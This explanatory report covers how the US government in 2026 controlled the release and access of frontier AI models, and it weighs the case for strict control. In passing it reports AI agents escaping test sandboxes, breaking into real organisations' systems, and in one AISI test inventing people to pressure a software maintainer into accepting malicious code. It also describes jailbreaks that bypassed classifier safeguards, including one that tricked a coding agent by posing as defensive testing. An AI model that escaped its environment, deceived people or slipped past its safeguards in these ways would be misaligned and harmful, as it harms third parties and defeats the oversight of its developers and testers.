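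Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies in a separate memorandum to work with industry so that their staff could widely use the most advanced models. The government was therefore seeking frontier AI for itself while deciding who else could have it.

### Requests that work like licences

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary the arrangement was. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic and well before the framework was ready, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. It said it was acting at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also objected to government vetting of users as "the long-term default", in a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*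 (2026).

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the broad release followed a day later. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", as quoted by the China researcher Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

Critics on the right and left have called the result licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get through it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.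 It objects that officials now set standards, choose early users and approve release dates without authority from Congress. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reported.

The White House's denial is legally correct. No statute required OpenAI to ask, and De Mooy notes that the government could not compel companies to hand over models for review unless it invoked something like the Defense Production Act. A developer could legally wait out the 30 days and release its model over official objections. But a formal licence system also works mainly through the consequences of ignoring it, and developers had just seen Commerce force two models off the market. The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" over a contract dispute,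 a step that a federal judge held unconstitutional.

The evidence that fear moved OpenAI is circumstantial. The company said it saw compliance as the best way to reach a wider release, and a firm might reason that way even if it did not fear the government. OpenAI's motive made little difference to people waiting to use GPT-5.6. The model was ready, but they could not use it, and they had no published rule to consult or official body to appeal to.

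### Who approves the customers?

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval for their partner lists, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House again said that participation was voluntary.

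Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but the government later provided better evidence when, in October, it had to list the records it was withholding from a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of the 30 were messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September. According to the list, the messages identified trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", whose names came from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office.

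So companies submitted lists of customers, and officials sent back the names they had cleared. The index does not show how many names officials rejected or what would have happened to a company that ignored their response. But the index is hard to reconcile with the claim that no permission was granted.

According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had access under these arrangements by early August. De Mooy considers the list of them the least examined part of the process and possibly the most consequential. The government has published no criteria for joining it. A small security firm that is not on the list cannot tell whether officials rejected it, whether the developer never nominated it, or what it could do to qualify.

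### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and then declined to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed it at the White House on 4 August and agreed to take part. Outsiders have learned about its contents mostly from people who were told about that meeting.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one person familiar with the briefing said neither phrase was clearly defined. Developers are to submit models close to ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in secure environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and the developer's own employees may face limits on access. Limiting employees' access goes further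 than most proposals for regulating AI, which have tended to ignore what a company does with a model before release.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That spares their developers a review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved. It also means the process does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most.

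On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over executive power, asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the criteria for access and the legal basis. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) is one party's account, but it identifies a real problem, which is that Congress cannot oversee terms it has not seen, and a company shut out of early access cannot find out why.

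On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework under a national security exemption, among other grounds, and warned that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with the position in August, when a White House official accepted that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

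The government cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the framework, but withheld that draft too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. As of early November, the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it.

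Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. An adversary who knew exactly how the NSA tests a model could learn what the agency fears, and customer lists are commercially sensitive. Neither reason justifies keeping the general procedure secret. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The public also has no other way to check the results, since the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

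### China's published rules

China wrote down its release rules three years earlier. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, in force since that August, cover services offered to the public in China but not research or internal tools. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Regulators look at the sources of training data, how the algorithm works and what safety controls it has.

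The process can be quick. Baidu released its Ernie Bot chatbot to the public sixteen days after the measures took effect, and by April 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services. Hogue-Spears concludes that China's rules are intrusive, but companies can plan around them because they are public, whereas the US government assembled its rules within a month and could still deny that they were rules.

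That is fair about procedure, but the two systems control different things. China's assessment mainly covers what a chatbot may say to the Chinese public, and it includes political demands that American companies would refuse. It was not designed to test whether a model can break into a power company, or to decide which foreigners may use it. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to add such tests to the existing filing when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos, because that would require new technical standards but no new legal theory.

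Chinese officials have begun to handle foreign users' access less openly, through private conversations with companies much like the ones in Washington. In the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including some they had not yet released. In April the state planning agency had also ordered Meta to undo its purchase, for about $2 billion, of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, after a national security review.

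Whether to restrict the publication of model weights is a harder decision for Beijing. Chinese companies have won users around the world, especially in poorer countries, by letting anyone download their models, and a ban on publishing weights would remove that advantage. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers found that it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models with their safeguards off. If a later open model closes that gap, Chinese officials will have to decide before its release whether to block it.

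## What happened when the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off that Friday night, after an order from the Commerce Department. The model came back on 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

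### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only tasks that were unlikely to do damage.

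A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had warned at launch that it could not rule out narrow ones.

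Anthropic told officials several times that the release was coming and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other, partly because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon and partly because of a quarrel over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. The White House says officials had by then threatened export controls, but a source close to Anthropic says in *They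 screwed us* (Axios, 2026) that the company acted without any such threat. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, so officials had the measure in mind before anyone at Amazon raised an alarm.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model found several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

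On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. The officials suggested that he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

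By Friday morning the matter had reached the White House chief of staff. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". That afternoon Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model. Bessent replied that this was a "bad decision".

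Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the rule. The letter gave no details of the suspected flaw. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for all customers worldwide.

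### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. American citizens in the United States could still legally use both models. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking internet addresses outside the country would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners living there.

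Business customers made the problem worse, because their software sends requests on behalf of staff whom the developer never sees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that employers might have to trace every connection between their software and the two models and check whether foreign employees or contractors could use them, even indirectly. Employers could not have completed these checks in an evening.

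The Commerce Department could have avoided some of this disruption. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology because it feared harming American business. With a similar exemption, Anthropic might have kept the models running for users in the United States and blocked everyone else by location. Location blocking would have been easier to evade but much less disruptive.

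The administration may have meant to stop everyone, not just foreigners, from using Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that it did, and that it used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model altogether. The events of that Friday support this. Before the letter went out, officials had asked Anthropic to remove the model entirely. One official also told Axios that it had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. Officials had no clear power to recall a model from Americans, so export law was the closest substitute. The letter alone does not prove what they intended, but this explanation fits the facts better than the idea that they overlooked the consequences.

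### The return, in stages

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many AI security experts think no current model can meet. The talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June, but two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal.

Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick lifted its licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export controls, and its return needed the agreement of the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable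 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others raise them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

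Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Lutnick also wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). "Approve" was an awkward word because the administration had disclaimed any licensing of AI models earlier that month.

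| Date | Customers who could use Fable 5 | Customers who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, by about 10 p.m. | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Organisations on the government's list, once Anthropic had reconnected them |
| 1 July | The general public, with stricter safeguards | A set of approved US organisations |

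Some of Mythos 5's intended users did not regain access as soon as the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for additional American and foreign Glasswing partners, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

### Recklessness or misunderstanding?

Administration officials blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak more than the jailbreak itself. One senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to work with them. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

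Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". A source close to the company told Axios that officials had phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited a national security threat without explaining it, and given Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Another source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

Neither side is a neutral source. Officials had to justify an unprecedented order, and most of them spoke anonymously. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and had assured its customers that Fable 5 was safe. Officials said they had trouble getting through because Amodei was at a wellness retreat that morning, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false".

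Their accounts conflict less than they seem to. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter arrived, so there was time for the long conversations officials described. But those conversations took place under an ultimatum, and an official might remember as pleading what the company remembered as a threat. Both sides accept that a bypass existed and that Amodei did not agree to pull the model. They disagree mainly about whether he also refused to fix the bypass, and no public record of the calls settles that.

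Officials also gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign military intelligence, while Sacks spoke about the jailbreak. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials had some suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. These reasons are compatible, since a foreign spy could use a jailbreak, but each calls for a different remedy.

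In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said no such review was needed. Yet according to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers did not consider the original safeguards weak, though they may have reached this view only after the order.

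### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities, although they are less capable than Fable 5. Fable 5 had demonstrated how to exploit only one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

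These results come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they are specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check. They show that the report's examples gave an attacker nothing new, but they cannot show what a more persistent attacker might have got from Fable 5 using the same method.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and appears to have been the only outside expert to do so. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's answers into working test scripts took several manual steps. She concluded that this was ordinary defensive work, and that nobody could block it without making the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris sits on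 a Commerce Department advisory committee and has long experience of export rules for security tools, but she also took a side by signing an open letter against the controls, as did dozens of other security professionals.

The officials had a reasonable answer, although they never gave it publicly. One team had found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch, and Anthropic itself considered the model behind those safeguards too dangerous for general release. Other researchers might have found a wider gap the following week. Officials had also heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and could not understand why the company would leave a known flaw in place. McGuire thought the risk was real and the response draconian, but did not know whether this flaw needed fixing within half a day or could have waited for more discussion. The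 public evidence suggests that it could have waited, though officials may have seen evidence they have not described.

### Did the order fit the threat?

If the danger was the jailbreak, restricting access by nationality was the wrong way to address it, because an American criminal could use the technique as easily as a foreign one. A rule about foreigners would have stopped the American only because it happened to shut down the whole service. The jailbreak also gave officials little reason to include Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and which Anthropic controlled by choosing its users.

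The suspicion about a China-linked group would explain why the order included Mythos 5, but the natural response is to remove the suspect user, as Anthropic had done with the telecommunications company a few weeks earlier. If the worry was foreign military intelligence in general, the order covered an enormous number of people with no connection to it. And if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans, a spy could still have gained access through an American accomplice. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products in China. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) adds that export controls on AI normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and do not take a working service away from a whole class of people.

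The order was a good way to stop anyone from using the bypass until Anthropic had closed it. But models that could reproduce everything in Amazon's report stayed on sale, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's examples did not reach that bar either, so the official's explanation makes sense only if officials feared what a jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock next.

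The letter of 26 June shows that Commerce could write a narrower rule. It let foreign employees of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom presumably worked on the models. Lutnick credited the change to safeguards against diversion and to progress in the talks, but Anthropic's foreign engineers seem unlikely to have become less of a risk in the meantime. The original order was sudden, broader than any of the threats officials named, and largely unexplained to Anthropic. The company could negotiate, but its customers, some of whose automated work had stopped halfway through, could only wait or switch to another model.

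### The case that control worked

Supporters of the order can point to its results. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to monitor the channels for reporting serious jailbreaks around the clock, and to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it had begun drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily a person could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could discover them. Officials and companies had no such scale on 12 June, and having one might have shortened the argument.

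The order probably also changed how other companies behave. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. If Amodei did at first refuse to act, government pressure led the company to make the repair sooner than it otherwise would have.

But the repair looks modest. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could do everything in Amazon's report. The user may still get the answer from this weaker model unless its safeguards stop the request. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, days after the return, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic said it would reduce the false alarms over the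 following weeks.

Some of the cooperation was also already under way before the shutdown. Anthropic described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had been working with the government for nearly two years to test models before release. It is also not clear that a better classifier required a shutdown. Anthropic could have trained it while the model stayed online, perhaps sending security-related requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime. The shutdown was necessary only if the company would not act without it or if the danger was too urgent to leave the model online, and officials have published no evidence of either.

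It is also unclear whether better safeguards persuaded officials to relent. Fox Business could not establish which changes had led to the decision. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that several outlets credited criticism from industry and a fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, though no official gave those reasons. Fortune (2026) judged that the model's return had effectively restored the situation of two weeks before. That is roughly true of who could use Fable 5, but Anthropic's position had changed because Commerce could now bring the controls back if it decided that the company had not kept its promises.

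## How strong is the case for strict control?

A government could avoid every fault of the Fable 5 order and still control access strictly. Advocates of strict control think the strongest models are now too dangerous for a company to sell openly as soon as they are ready. Most of their evidence concerns hacking, but *After Mythos*, a memo on national security policy by Rosen and Covino, predicts that other risks, including threats to biosecurity, will follow without further safeguards.

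### Attacks and accidents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign run largely through its own coding agent, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built software that fed the agent one task after another, and tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then scouted networks, exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. It did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

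Few of the intrusions succeeded. The model invented some results, so the operators had to check its work by hand, and most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones. The campaign was new in how much work a small team could hand over to the model. It also supports keeping models closed, because Anthropic could spot it only by watching how customers used a model on its own servers. If the group had downloaded an equally capable model, no developer would have been watching. However, the group got access even though Anthropic did not offer its products in China.

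The incidents of 2026 had no hostile operator. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated. They obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases the company found in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Meta disclosed a similar intrusion in August. In September The Indian Express reported that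 Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an accident of its own in its *Incident Report*. In late July it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted nineteen such actions, seventeen by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some agents had received a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but others behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed.

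Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models were looking for a path through a computer system, as instructed, and that people had failed to enforce a boundary. That is a fair reading of the Hugging Face case, but it fits the British case less well, since nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, testers had also removed or reduced the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

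These incidents support strict control less directly than they seem to. Staff at leading developers and a government institute ran the tests, and they would be near the top of any official list of trusted users. A rule about who may use a released model would therefore have stopped none of the intrusions. The incidents do show what a capable model might do for a careless or hostile owner who had removed its safeguards.

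### What the hardest test found

The best evidence on how quickly the danger is growing comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break through by itself. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company and contains a planted way in. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

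*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

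The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and that the network had automated defences but no security team to respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as intruders with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore strong evidence about moving through a hardened network from inside, but weaker evidence about breaking in or staying hidden. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and the test may understate the models' abilities in other respects because they had no internet access.

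A test on real software and hardware had more mixed results. The security company Irregular gives models targets with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Even with these reservations, the change within a year is very large. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government assessment from March 2026 in which no public model could finish a realistic simulated attack on a company. They concluded that AI did not yet give attackers access to organisations with sound basic security. Zero Energy makes that conclusion hard to maintain, at least where an attacker already has a foothold.

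In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recorded a reasonable reply from sceptics. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet OpenAI put it on general sale and no catastrophe followed. But that was over only about two months, and OpenAI sold the model with safeguards. This suggests that a closed model with working safeguards can be much less dangerous than its raw test scores imply, but it is only weak evidence of how dangerous the same abilities would be in a model that anyone can modify.

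### Why a delay might help

Strict control could give defenders the kind of head start that Project Glasswing offered. If defenders find and fix a flaw first, an attacker with the same model gains nothing from finding it. Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to search a copy of their own research platform for flaws. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

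The head start is useful only if flaws are fixed in time. Rosen and Covino think limited access gives defenders an advantage only when agencies and companies quickly share what they find. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier models are already finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. If so, giving the model to more defenders would uncover more flaws but do little to get them fixed.

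Advocates of open models argue that openness helps defenders too. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Papadatos is probably right about the difference in speed, but that difference also means that delaying access by a few months will do little for the hospital unless somebody uses those months to help it.

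### Why not leave the decision to the company?

A developer loses revenue each week it delays releasing a model, and it may lose customers to a rival. If someone uses the model to attack a power company, other people suffer most of the harm. Advocates of strict control conclude that the developer should not be the only judge of whether the model is ready.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the concern. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for hacking, the top tier of its safety framework. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days. The public learned about the Zero Energy result two weeks after that. OpenAI did tighten the safeguards for the launch, and it vets customers who want broader help with security work. These precautions may well be adequate, but outsiders largely have to trust the company's own measurements. In one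 set of OpenAI tests that tried to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a considerable improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Some of the companies' employees seem to share the worry. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" is vague, and alarmed staff have more reason to talk to a reporter than staff who are not alarmed. But these employees know the models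 well, and those with shares in their employer would lose money from a long delay.

Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and the test incidents support this. Rosen and Covino note that developers usually deploy their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them, and that outside testing of such models is voluntary and uneven. Anyone persuaded by the case for control should therefore want some controls to begin well before release.

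None of this shows that a security agency would judge better. Officials have their own interests. In June, government testers reportedly thought well of the safeguards on a model that other officials had just forced off the market. The argument about conflicts of interest supports independent review, which a civilian regulator or an accredited private evaluator could also do.

### Weights that nobody can recall

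The most persuasive argument for strict control is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights, whereas officials who wrongly hold back a safe model can allow it a month later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, blocking requests and banning users all depend on controlling access to the model, so the developer permanently loses these options on publication. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after publication, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

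AISI also lists benefits of open weights. Organisations can run the models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular jobs, and rely on a version that nobody can change or withdraw. Some safety research is impossible without the weights.

The argument from irreversibility is much weaker for a closed model. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving the order, so its release was reversible, although anything an attacker did with it in the meantime might not have been. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can release it gradually, monitor it closely, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It therefore makes sense to demand much stronger evidence of safety for publishing weights than for opening a service. The main complication is theft, since stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones.

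### How much time does control buy?

Restricting a model delays the spread of its abilities only until somebody else publishes a comparable one. In July 2026 the best candidate was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested how well it could hack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The ExploitBench test measures how far a model can get from a known flaw towards a working attack, using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The best closed models reached it on about twenty of the 41 tasks.

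The testers also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about twenty hours. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, far less often than the best closed models. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The testers could run only a small selection of tests on Kimi K3, and they had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from those models. Despite these limits, the results show that in July the closed models had a substantial lead in the most dangerous skills, and that one downloadable model could already attack a weakly defended network by itself.

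The Decoder raised the possibility that distillation explains Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American developers block answers that would help with attacks, so a rival that trains on their models' answers may gain general ability without much hacking skill. The evidence for this is thin so far, but if it is right, safeguards on a model's output slow the spread of dangerous skills even when the model is on general sale.

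Several groups have estimated how many months open models lag behind closed ones by finding when closed models first performed as well as the best open models do now. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines several hacking tests, while an estimate by Epoch AI covers general ability. The latest evidence, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than earlier ones.

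| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | The best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
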